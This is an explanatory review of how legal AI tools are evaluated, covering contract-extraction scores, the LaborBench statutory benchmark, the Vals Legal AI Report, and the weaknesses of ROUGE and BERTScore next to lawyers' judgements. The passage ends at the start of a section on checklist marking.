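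In the 2026 contract study, the model with the best F1 may not be the most useful. The table shows four of the six models, with scores pooled across all fields. The last two columns are estimates calculated from precision, recall and the 508 annotations.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed items | False finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 64 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 71 | 121 |
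| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 70 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 50 | 210 |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest F1 of the six models but missed the fewest items. It missed 14 fewer than Olava Extract, a small model trained on contracts, but made 107 more false finds. A lawyer would therefore be better off with GPT-5.4 if a miss is more than about seven and a half times as bad as a false find. If rejecting a false find takes two minutes, the break-even point is a miss that is as bad as losing 15 minutes. The harm depends on the item missed, and could be far greater than that for a termination right in a company purchase but might be nothing for a contract title.

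F1 cannot reflect any of this because it treats one miss and one false find as equally bad. A more general formula has a weight, β:

F(β) = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

TP is the number of correct finds, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false finds. With β = 1, the score is ordinary F1. With β = 2, a miss counts four times as much as a false find, and Olava Extract's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. With β = 3, a miss counts nine times as much, and GPT-5.4 moves ahead. Anyone choosing a tool should first set β according to how much harm misses and false finds would do in their work.

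Misses are also harder to discover than false finds. A lawyer can usually reject a false find by reading the passage that comes with it. To discover a missed clause, the lawyer has to reread the document, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

False finds still take time to check, especially when they cite several provisions that don't support them. In the LaborBench study, Afane and colleagues asked Westlaw AI whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. It answered "true" and cited four provisions, on child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the collection of food stamp debts. None of them authorises the deduction, but a lawyer would have to look up all four to find out. If nobody reviews the finds, a false one may be the worse error, for example when an agency withholds money it has no power to withhold.

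The contract study's ranking has weaknesses. Employees of Onit, the company that built Olava Extract, wrote the paper. The lead over Gemini is 0.02 on 24 contracts, each model ran once, and the paper has no confidence intervals. It calls the results "human-comparable", although no lawyers did the extraction task for comparison. At least two lawyers annotated each contract and a senior lawyer settled disagreements, but they did not recheck the contracts after seeing the models' results, so some of the 210 "false finds" could be clauses that the lawyers overlooked.

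### LaborBench and the attorneys' omissions

LaborBench, the set of questions on state unemployment insurance, shows how much such oversights can matter. *AI for Statutory Simplification* explains how the US Department of Labor's comparison tables for 2023 were turned into the benchmark's reference answers. One table lists the states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one. The reference answer is therefore "yes" for Alaska, Arkansas and California, which are in the table, and "no" for Alabama and Arizona, which are not.

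Many of the "no" answers therefore mean only that the attorneys did not list the state. If they overlooked a provision, a tool that finds it is scored as raising a false alarm. The tables do not cite the statutes, so checking an entry means searching the state's code again.

Afane and colleagues tested their research tool STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions. They published the results below, along with those of a program that always answers "yes".

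| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| STARA | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, corrected | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI raised 596 false alarms, while Lexis+ AI raised only 97 but missed about 70% of the provisions.

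The first row gives the always-"yes" program an F1 of 0.67, which follows from its precision of 0.50 and recall of 1.00. The paper's text wrongly gives 73%, and even 0.67 is probably too high. Westlaw AI had 596 false alarms and a precision of 0.50, so it must also have had about 596 correct finds. These were 91% of the "yes" answers in the reference, so the reference has about 655 of them, for 40% of the questions. STARA's row gives almost the same number. The always-"yes" program would then have a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of about 0.57.

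On these figures, Westlaw AI does better than the program that always answers "yes", although the paper concludes the opposite. But it still does slightly worse than a program that always answered "no", which would be about 60% accurate.

The paper also compares STARA with an earlier retrieval system that it describes as the best of those tested on LaborBench, with an F1 of 0.67. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, 0.67 is the average F1 of all the systems that used retrieval. The best had an F1 of 0.69, and another was 72% accurate. STARA's lead is still large, but a few points smaller than this comparison suggests.

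The three tools also got different prompts. STARA and Lexis+ AI received the full background to each question, which ran to more than 1,500 characters for the question on farm workers. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the definitions. In the paper's printed example for the question on alcohol and drugs, Westlaw AI gets a question about gross misconduct instead. This may be a misprint, but if it is not, some of Westlaw AI's errors were answers to a different question.

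The form of the request affected Lexis+ AI's answers too. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all states at once, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who needs the answer for only a few states is better off asking about just those.

#### What the rereading found

The researchers reread the statutes and found 135 omissions by the attorneys. Correcting for them raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The largest group concerned when a state may let people keep overpaid benefits. For California, the attorneys had listed only financial hardship, but section 1375 of the state's code also covers people who were not at fault, if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", and people whose employer had induced or pressured them. Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none. Afane and colleagues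 suggest that the attorneys missed provisions that were unusually worded or hard to find in definitions and cross-references.

Some of the corrections are open to argument, though they may well be right. The researchers counted Missouri as an omission because a section of its code contains an "alternate base period", a second way to calculate whether someone has earned enough to qualify. But parts of that section depend on a federal stimulus act of 2009, and the attorneys may have left Missouri out on purpose. The researchers also credited STARA with a Minnesota programme that they considered equivalent to self-employment assistance.

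#### Errors that the correction could not find

The researchers checked the answers on which STARA and the attorneys disagreed, but did not systematically recheck the roughly 800 on which both said "no". If both missed a provision, the shared error still counts as a correct answer.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many such errors remain. STARA found 87% of the provisions that the attorneys listed. If it also found 87% of those they omitted, the 135 omissions it caught imply that the attorneys omitted about 155 in total. About 20 would still be undetected, and STARA's true accuracy would be about 91%.

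However, this assumes that STARA and the attorneys miss different things, which is doubtful. To save computing time, STARA first searched for particular words and phrases, then had a language model read the results, so it could miss provisions with unusual wording, as the attorneys did. If it found only half of the omissions, another 135 would remain unfound and its accuracy would be about 84%. Rereading a random sample of the 800 shared "no" answers would have narrowed this range considerably.

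It may be unfair to count some of STARA's misses as errors, because it searched only statutes, while the attorneys' tables also include rules from regulations or agency interpretations. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, the rules on seeking part-time work are outside the statutes, so STARA could not have found them. The corrected score still seems to count these misses as errors. The paper reports 69 misses in all, although its recall figures imply about 86.

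The commercial tools' scores were never fully corrected for the attorneys' omissions. A full correction would not necessarily have raised them, because a tool that misses a provision is marked right when the attorneys missed it too. On the three questions that the researchers checked for all the tools, STARA had found seven provisions that the attorneys had omitted. Lexis+ AI had found three of the seven, so correcting the reference would turn three of its errors into right answers and four of its right answers into errors.

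The 92% figure covers all 1,647 questions, most of which nobody rechecked, so it is less certain than the finding that STARA was right in 135 of its 181 apparent false alarms. The ranking of the tools is more certain than the size of the gaps between them, because STARA led by 19 points in accuracy even before the correction.

### Extraction compared with lawyers' work

Unlike these studies, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) had lawyers do the same extraction task as the tools under the same conditions. Law firms supplied 30 extraction questions about 29 documents, with reference answers. Independent lawyers and four legal AI products received the same instructions. The lawyers received the questions as ordinary client work, had two weeks to reply, and did not know they were part of a study.

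| | Extraction score (%) | Published margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey Assistant | 75.1 | ± 3.2 |
| CoCounsel | 73.2 | ± 3.1 |
| Lawyers | 71.1 | ± 3.2 |
| Vincent AI | 69.2 | ± 3.2 |
| Oliver | 64.0 | ± 3.4 |

The margins are too small to support the report's conclusion that Harvey Assistant and CoCounsel outperformed the lawyers. They are about one standard error for 204 independent checks (the single points on which a model grader passed or failed an answer), and a 95% confidence interval would extend about two standard errors on either side.

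The checks were not independent either. One question asked for 40 fields from each of three credit agreements, for a total of 120 checks. The published scores on that question are consistent with this total, since each is a whole number of checks out of 120. The other 29 questions had 84 checks between them. Vals AI weighted all the questions equally, so the credit agreement question counted for only a thirtieth of the score, although it supplied more than half of the checks. With 30 questions as the real sample, the standard error could be as high as eight points, so a four-point lead over the lawyers is little evidence of better performance.

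The weighting also affects which product comes first. On the credit agreements, CoCounsel extracted 61.7% of the fields correctly, the lawyers 39.2% and Harvey Assistant 36.7%. If every check counted equally, and the products did about as well on the other checks as their average scores suggest, CoCounsel would score roughly 67% and Harvey Assistant 53%, about the same as the lawyers. The published ranking is more relevant to a firm that mostly pulls single clauses from short agreements, while the credit agreement results are more relevant to one that fills large tables from loan documents.

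Every product could copy out a section headed "Assignment". When asked for any text on disclaimers of warranties, each found one or two of the three relevant clauses. Another question asked for "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer terms as good as any other customer's. The contract didn't use that name, but it promised access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The lawyers and CoCounsel found the sentence, Harvey Assistant returned something irrelevant, and the other two products found nothing.

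CoCounsel lost some marks for a reason that had little to do with legal skill. It normally answers in its own words and puts the exact contract language in footnotes, but the grader saw only the main answer. Vals AI had failed answers reviewed a second time but does not describe a similar review of passes. As with STARA, reviewing only failures can correct unfair ones but leaves undeserved passes in place. Companies could withdraw a product from any task before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from extraction, so the table may leave out weaker results.

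All these products have changed since early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lincoln and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 but did not compare them with lawyers or have lawyers review the outputs. A better test would have lawyers and current models extract information from the same contracts, then have other lawyers recheck the disagreements and a sample of the agreements without knowing the source of each answer.

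## Summaries scored by word overlap and by legal readers

Summaries are harder for a program to check than extracted dates, because two good summaries of the same judgment may have few words in common. To score hundreds of summaries, researchers usually compare each one with a reference summary from a court, publisher or lawyer and measure how much the two overlap. The standard measure is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, and a common alternative is BERTScore. Both are cheap and fast, but readers with legal training often prefer summaries with lower scores.

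### How ROUGE and BERTScore work

ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose the output contains m words (or pairs), the reference contains r, and k of them match. A word that occurs three times in one text and twice in the other counts as two matches. Then

precision = k / m

recall = k / r

F1 = 2k / (m + r)

The last line is the usual harmonic mean of precision and recall in a shorter form.

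ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has L words, and m and r are the lengths of the two texts in words, then

precision = L / m

recall = L / r

F1 = 2L / (m + r)

BERTScore tries to give credit for paraphrases as well. It has four steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens.
2. Run each text through a language model such as BERT, which turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it.
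3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each token in the output and each token in the reference. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.
4. Match each token with the most similar token in the other text, and average the similarities.

Precision is the average over the tokens in the output, recall is the average over the tokens in the reference, and F1 combines the two as before. "Lessee" can now count as a near match for "tenant". The scale depends on the language model and on whether the researchers rescale the result, so BERTScores from different papers are seldom comparable.

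### A reversed holding

A reference summary might read, "The court held that the tenant was not liable for the rent." One summary repeats the sentence without "not". Another reads, "Judgment went for the lessee, who owed nothing."

All 11 words of the first summary appear in the 12-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 11 / (11 + 12) = 0.96. The second has 8 words and shares only "for" and "the" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 2 / (8 + 12) = 0.20.

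| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out "not" (wrong) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase (right) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

ROUGE-2 penalises the missing word a little more because the omission breaks two word pairs, "was not" and "not liable", but nine of the reference's 11 pairs still match. In a summary of several hundred words, the omission would change any of these scores too little to notice.

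BERTScore would probably give the paraphrase a higher score than ROUGE does, but it would probably still score the wrong summary above the paraphrase. Every word in the wrong summary also appears in the reference, and only one of the reference's twelve words, "not", is missing from the summary.

### CaseSumm

*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest comparison of these scores with legal readers' assessments. It pairs 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their official summaries, called syllabuses. An attorney employed by the Court writes each syllabus and the justices approve it, so it is about as authoritative as a reference summary can be.

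Modern syllabuses set out the facts, then give the issues and conclusions in a section headed "Held:". The researchers used only the 6,683 cases with a syllabus in this format. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 5,455 of them and kept 622 for testing. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, using only a prompt, and Mistral 7B without fine-tuning. For comparison, they added human-written summaries from Oyez, a free public website, and Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The scores below are out of 100.

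| Summary | Average words | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 447 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 64.6 |
| Oyez | 332 | 28.5 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Westlaw (156 cases) | 142 | 32.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 59.9 |
| Mistral, not fine-tuned | 126 | 23.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 54.0 |

Fine-tuned Mistral had the highest F1, but F1 mostly follows summary length. Mistral's precision was slightly lower than GPT-4's, so its whole lead came from recall, which tends to rise with length because a longer summary has more chances to match the reference. If every word of a 321-word summary matched a syllabus of the average length, 750 words, its ROUGE-1 recall would be only 0.43 and its F1 0.60. For a 447-word summary, recall could reach 0.60 and F1 0.75. The summaries by Westlaw's editors had the highest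 precision in the table but the second-lowest F1.

GPT-4 also had a somewhat different task. Its prompt called for a concise summary in language "suitable for an educated general audience". A program had chosen that wording because it gave the best ROUGE-2 scores in tests on ten examples. Mistral had been fine-tuned on thousands of syllabuses and had learned to imitate their length and style.

The BERTScores may also leave out some of the holdings. The researchers used a version of BERT that reads at most 512 tokens, and the standard software cuts off anything beyond that. With default settings, it would have compared only about the first 400 words of each syllabus, which are often mostly facts.

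Length also affects comparisons over time. Opinions and syllabuses have both become longer, while the other summaries have hardly changed, so the gap between precision and recall is wider for recent cases. A summariser can appear to get worse on newer opinions just because the Court now writes longer syllabuses.

#### What the law students preferred

Heddaya and colleagues then paid second- and third-year law students to read opinions and five summaries of each: the official syllabus and those from fine-tuned Mistral, GPT-4, Oyez and Westlaw. The students did not know where each summary came from. They ranked the five from best to worst on four qualities:

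- completeness, meaning that the summary had everything needed to understand the facts, judgment and reasoning
- exclusion of irrelevant matter
- clarity
- legal style, as if an experienced lawyer had written it

They also reported factual errors.

The students most often preferred GPT-4's summaries, especially for clarity. They ranked the official syllabuses no higher than the two models' summaries on any of the four qualities. This undermines the use of ROUGE here more than Mistral's lead does, because a summary could get a perfect score only by reproducing the syllabus, which the students liked less than GPT-4's summary. That doesn't necessarily make the syllabus a bad summary, since a practising lawyer who needs every holding might well choose the longer text.

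Fine-tuned Mistral matched the syllabuses on all four qualities but made more factual errors. Students found at least one error in about 20% of its summaries. They reported only ten errors in total, so the 20% figure reflects at most ten summaries with errors. GPT-4 had about as few errors as the syllabuses and Oyez.

The researchers checked the summaries that students had flagged against the opinions. In a Texas death penalty case, Mistral wrote that the district court had ruled for the prisoner and held the state's scheme unconstitutional, but the court had rejected all of the prisoner's arguments. Another summary cited the precedent *Sherbert v. Verner* as "Sherbert v. Velelline" and gave the wrong volume and page. Mistral also described a law school applicant as Black when the opinion strongly implied that he was white.

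GPT-4's errors were harder to spot. In its summary of a case about displaying the American flag, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol. The Court actually assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid, but still found the statute unconstitutional as applied. A reader who relied on the summary would know who won but might cite the case for something the Court did not decide.

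Heddaya and colleagues also measured the share of a summary's distinct words that were absent from the opinion. Fine-tuned Mistral had the highest share, at 41.7%, compared with 37.9% for Oyez, and they suggest this may be related to its errors. New words are often harmless paraphrases, but a program can list names and citations that don't appear in the opinion so that a reader can check them. This doesn't require a reference summary.

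#### How far the scores agreed with the students

For each opinion, the researchers ranked the summaries by their scores and correlated this ranking with the students' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows averages over the opinions.

| Quality ranked by students | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
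| Completeness | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Excluding irrelevant matter | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Clarity | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Legal style | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

ROUGE is thus moderately useful for judging completeness but useless for judging clarity. The negative correlations in the second row make sense if longer summaries match more of the syllabus but also contain more that students consider unnecessary. Some of the agreement on completeness may come from the easiest comparison, since Westlaw's very short summaries did poorly on both ROUGE and the students' assessments. It is also unclear whether the ROUGE rankings included the syllabus itself, which would always come first.

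G-Eval uses a version of GPT-4 to grade summaries. The model receives a criterion and a summary, usually with the opinion as well, and gives a score without needing a reference summary. The last column shows its results for the same four qualities that the students rated. G-Eval's standard criteria, such as relevance and coherence, gave similar results.

Heddaya and colleagues conclude that G-Eval agrees with people no better than ROUGE does, which holds for completeness and style but not for clarity, where G-Eval was better and ROUGE had no value. GPT-4 had the highest or joint highest average G-Eval score on all eight criteria, so G-Eval and the students had the same overall winner. On factual consistency, fine-tuned Mistral scored 3.1 out of 5, the lowest of the five, and the others scored between 3.7 and 4.4. The correlations don't cover factual consistency because the students counted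 errors instead of ranking summaries by accuracy.

A GPT-4 grader could favour GPT-4's writing, which weakens these results as evidence for G-Eval. The paper also names two versions of the model in different places, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

The sample was small, with 57 readings of 33 opinions. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of at least half a place in average rank. The correlations are also imprecise. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an average over 33 opinions has a standard error of about 0.09. ROUGE's correlations with completeness and irrelevant matter are probably real, but the difference between 0.54 for ROUGE-1 and 0.45 for BERTScore could easily be due to chance.

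### When the ranking is upside down

In two other studies, legal readers ranked the systems in nearly the opposite order to ROUGE. The earlier study, *Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. Three legal experts (two recent law graduates and a senior law lecturer) scored 35 summaries from 0 to 5, produced by applying seven methods to five Indian Supreme Court judgments.

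The experts gave the highest average rating, 3.9, to DSDR, a simple method that copies sentences from the judgment. Legal-Pegasus and BART, two neural networks that write their own sentences, averaged 3.0 and 2.8. But on a larger set of 100 judgments, DSDR had the lowest ROUGE-L score of the three, at 0.27, compared with 0.34 for Legal-Pegasus and 0.33 for BART. Length cannot explain this, because the researchers limited every summary to the length of the reference. The choice of metric also matters, since DSDR and BART scored almost the same on ROUGE-1, and BERTScore barely differed between any of the methods.

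Shukla and colleagues report a correlation with the experts' overall marks of 0.21 for ROUGE-1 and 0.07 for BERTScore. For each of seven methods, they calculated the correlation across its summaries of five judgments, and then averaged the seven results. The figures therefore indicate whether the metrics can be used to identify a method's better summaries, but not whether they can be used to identify the better method. With so few judgments, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

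In a more recent Icelandic study, *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained small models to summarise Supreme Court rulings. Some versions had only ordinary fine-tuning, while others were trained further, using either DPO or RLHF, on pairs of summaries with one marked as better. The main reviewer, a practising attorney with more than five years' experience, ranked the summaries of 25 rulings and scored their legal accuracy from 1 to 5.

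| Model | ROUGE-1 | Attorney's average rank (1 is best) | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 0.34 | 3.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 0.31 | 3.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned only | 0.31 | 3.52 | 2.04 |
| GPT-SW3, fine-tuned only | 0.28 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3 with RLHF | 0.27 | 2.20 | 2.56 |

The attorney ranked the model with the highest ROUGE score last and the model with the lowest score first. The human-written summaries scored 4.8 for legal accuracy, far higher than any model's summaries. Some of the models' summaries contradicted themselves about the outcome or confused the parties. For example, one said that a claimant had asked the court to dismiss his own claim.

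This may be partly because Harðarson and colleagues had used ROUGE to decide how long to train the models and which one should produce the pairs of summaries. A developer who keeps choosing the highest-scoring version tends to get one that suits the metric, whether or not it is better for the reader. The winning DPO model got full marks for accuracy on some rulings but often got only 1 or 2.

One attorney's ranking is limited evidence. Two more experts ranked the summaries of five of the rulings and broadly agreed about the best models, but they put the GPT-SW3 model with DPO fourth instead of last. The models were also small and weak even for 2025, so readers can learn little about current systems from the accuracy scores.

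### Short passages that matter

The most important part of a legal summary often takes up only a few words. In a set of UK Supreme Court press summaries that Shukla and colleagues also used as references, the final judgment accounts for about 5% of the text, so a summary that left out who won could lose very little of its ROUGE score. In the Indian study, the experts also rated how well each summary covered the final ruling. DSDR averaged 4.2 out of 5, Legal-Pegasus 1.4 and BART 0.9.

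Names and dates cause the same difficulty. For *Multi-LexSum*, Shen, Lo and colleagues (2022) worked with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which publishes summaries of large US civil rights cases. Trained lawyers and law students write the summaries from court documents that often exceed 200 pages per case. The researchers wanted to know whether BART's drafts would save the writers work.

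The first drafts were so poor that the Clearinghouse's experts thought correcting them would take longer than starting again. BART tended to invent key details, such as the filing date or the name of the court. To make the task easier, the researchers had writers select the relevant passages from the documents, and BART wrote one paragraph at a time from those selections.

Two trained writers then edited drafts for 40 new cases. They rated the drafts 0.43 on average, on a scale from 0 (completely unusable) to 3 (perfect), where 1 meant more than half of the text needed editing. They changed 87 tokens per paragraph, equal to about three-quarters of an average paragraph, and made the drafts 65% longer. This took them 180 hours, or 4.5 hours per case, while writing a typical summary from scratch takes one to four hours. The comparison is rough because there was no control group, but it gives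 no sign that the drafts saved time.

The ROUGE scores did not reflect this. ROUGE-1 was 45.6 out of 100 and ROUGE-2 was 30.0, compared with 48.8 and 23.8 for BART in the main benchmark. Even these scores were inflated, because the reference for each draft was the writers' edited version of it.

A summary that is more faithful to the judgment can also get a lower word-overlap score. In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024) added to several models' prompts an instruction to avoid hallucinations and inconsistencies. On Indian judgments, the share of names in ChatGPT's summaries that appeared in the judgment rose from 90.1% to 91.7%, and the share of numbers rose from 95.6% to 97.9%. But ROUGE-2 F1 fell from 0.186 to 0.128. The summaries contained fewer names, 13.9 on average instead of 16.5, so they had less that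 could match the reference.

The lower ROUGE score reflects a real loss of information, but ROUGE doesn't measure the improvement in accuracy, so someone choosing a prompt by ROUGE alone would have rejected the more careful one. Measuring the share of a summary's names that appear in the source is a useful extra check, but it would not catch a summary that swaps the buyer and the seller, because both names are in the judgment.

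### Results more favourable to ROUGE

ROUGE did better in a German study. Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, generated "guiding principles", the short statements of the main legal points that Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes with its judgments. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model once on ordinary judgments and once on judgments with tags around statutes, court decisions and other legal references. Their baseline was LexRank, which copies two central sentences from the judgment.

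Five of the paper's authors, all with legal training, reviewed the results for 60 judgments. Two of them were fully qualified lawyers. Three reviewers read each summary without knowing which system had produced it, and the majority decided whether it met each requirement.

| | LexRank | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
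| Covers every legal point | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Covers at least three-quarters of the points | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Only necessary information | 2% | 23% | 20% |
| No error in legal reasoning | 85% | 82% | 80% |

ROUGE ranked the systems correctly for coverage but understated a large improvement. The share of summaries with most of the legal points more than doubled between LexRank and the tagged model, while ROUGE-1 rose by only about 0.05. Steffes and colleagues also found low to medium positive correlations between individual scores and the reviewers' decisions on coverage.

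The order was reversed for legal correctness. The differences were only one to three judgments out of 60, too small to show that LexRank was more accurate, but higher ROUGE scores brought no visible gain in correctness. LexRank made errors even though it only copies sentences. Two sentences that are correct in the judgment can mislead when they appear together without the text between them.

Even the 80% figure is too favourable to the model. The reviewers marked errors only in the parts of a summary that corresponded to the official guiding principles, so an invented citation in an additional sentence did not count. They reported that many summaries cited judgments or legal literature that did not exist. One summary would have been as good as the official version without its false citation. None of the systems was good enough for practical use without a lawyer's corrections.

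*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a closer match between ROUGE and human ratings. The raters were master's students in computing and engineering, not lawyers, and they rated five models' summaries of 30 patents. The comparison of metrics and ratings covers only this one experiment, although the paper calls it a meta-analysis.

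The researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. ROUGE-1 and the students' overall ratings ranked eight pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, so tau was (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. ROUGE-1 matched the students' accuracy ratings on nine pairs, so tau was 0.8. ROUGE-L had the same tau values, while those for ROUGE-2 and BERTScore were between 0.2 and 0.4.

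None of these correlations was statistically significant, and significance is hard to reach with only five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and only a perfect match between two rankings would pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. A tau of 0.8 has a p-value of about 0.08. The paper's own significance marks are unreliable, because it marks a tau of 0.8 as significant between two of the human ratings but not between ROUGE-1 and a human rating.

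ROUGE did get the best model wrong. The students gave GPT-3.5 an overall rating of 4.45 out of 5, and no other model got more than 2.6. But XLNet had the highest ROUGE-1 score, at 0.52, compared with 0.43 for GPT-3.5. The patents had no reference summaries, so the scores appear to compare each summary with the patent text itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that XLNet scored so well because it copied whole sentences from that text.

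### What ROUGE can still do

ROUGE remains the most common metric for summaries, as Steffes and colleagues note, and it is good for detecting failures. In the CaseSumm experiment, Mistral's ROUGE-1 F1 was 20.0 without fine-tuning and 48.1 with it. Without fine-tuning, it summarized long opinions in 126 words, and even a reader with no legal training could see that something was wrong. During development, a sudden drop in ROUGE can be a sign that a program has cut off its input or that a model has returned empty text.

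Word overlap can also detect copying. Heddaya and colleagues had planned to include summaries from Justia, another legal website, as an independent human comparison. But these summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.97 against the official syllabuses, which confirmed that Justia had taken much of the text from the syllabuses, so the researchers left them out.

ROUGE is most useful as a measure of coverage when the summaries are about the same length and come from the same set of cases. Reporting word count, precision and recall alongside F1 would show when a system leads only because it writes more. Shukla and colleagues also calculate recall separately for each part of the reference, such as the facts, the reasoning and the final judgment. A summary that omits the ruling then scores low on that part, although one that reverses the ruling would still score well.

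Comparing ROUGE scores from different datasets is much less useful because the reference summaries differ in kind. Akter, Çano and colleagues (2025) reviewed 123 papers in *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*. The reference summaries they described include headnotes for Indian judgments, press summaries for British ones and short catchphrases for Australian ones. A catchphrase helps a lawyer find a case, while a press summary explains the decision to the public, so the same output could score well against one and badly against the other.

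ROUGE is least useful for choosing between two good summarisers, which is now the usual decision. All the summaries in these studies came from models released in 2024 or earlier, and many had faults that any reader would notice. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, so their summaries are more likely to differ in emphasis, wording or a single legal point, all of which word overlap measures poorly. A lawyer can learn more by checking each summary against a list of the points it must contain, because a correct holding then gets credit however it is worded, and a summary that reverses the holding fails.

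## Marking by points, checklists and rubrics

To check an output against a list, a marker needs to know what belongs on the list, how finely to divide it, and what to do with statements that are not on it. Researchers have answered these questions differently, and their answers affect the score about as much as the quality of the writing does.

### Pointwise scoring of summaries

The simplest source for the list is a reference summary. *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries* (Tan, Grail and Quartey, 2024) describes a method in which a person or a model first breaks both the reference and the output into single points. For each reference point, the marker then looks for an output point that makes the same statement, even if the wording differs. The share of reference points with a match is the summary's recall. The share of output points with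 a match would be its precision, but the experiment measured only recall.

The first step, splitting the text into points, is harder for law than for news. Earlier methods split text into single clauses, which works for a football report. Suppose a legal summary says that the Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's finding that some online listings did not target UK consumers. Those methods would produce "the Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court" and "the listings did not target UK consumers". The first omits what the courts disagreed about, and the second presents the rejected finding as fact. Tan and colleagues therefore use longer points, which keep the name of the court or party behind each statement and leave a conditional sentence whole if splitting it would change its meaning.

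A list of factors is split into one point per factor. If a court relied on the scale of a publication, the claimant's situation and the gravity of the statements to find serious harm, that makes three points, each repeating the words about the court and serious harm. To stop sentences that list factors from dominating the score, each word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the original paragraph divided by the number of times it occurs in the points taken from it, up to a maximum of 1. A word that occurs once in the paragraph and once in each of the three points counts for a third each time. A reference point that the output only partly covers gets half credit.

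The data covered seven UK Supreme Court cases, with the court's press summaries as references and five model-written summaries of each case. Three cases supplied examples for the prompts, which left 20 summaries from the other four for testing. People carried out both steps by hand, and the researchers compared the resulting recall scores with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and older metrics.

| Method | Correlation with hand-marked recall | Typical error (0 to 1 scale) |
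|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.035 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 | 0.134 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.52 | 0.171 |

The comparison favours the pointwise method because the human scores came from the same procedure. It is good evidence that a model can do this marking almost as well as people, at least on four cases, but it doesn't show that lawyers would prefer the summaries with the highest recall.

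The model was also less reliable on single points than on totals. About 40% of the pairs it matched were not matches according to the human annotators. Many of these errors linked one output point to several reference points, and a later step that limited each output point to one match removed much of their effect. Even then, about one in eight of the reference points the model counted as covered were missing from the summary. The method is therefore less reliable for a lawyer who wants to know what a particular summary left out than for a developer who wants an average across summaries.

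### Gavel's 26-item checklist

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses the same checklist for every case, one that experts designed for an earlier benchmark. The paper evaluates summaries of US civil rights lawsuits from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the source of the Multi-LexSum summaries.

| Group | Items |
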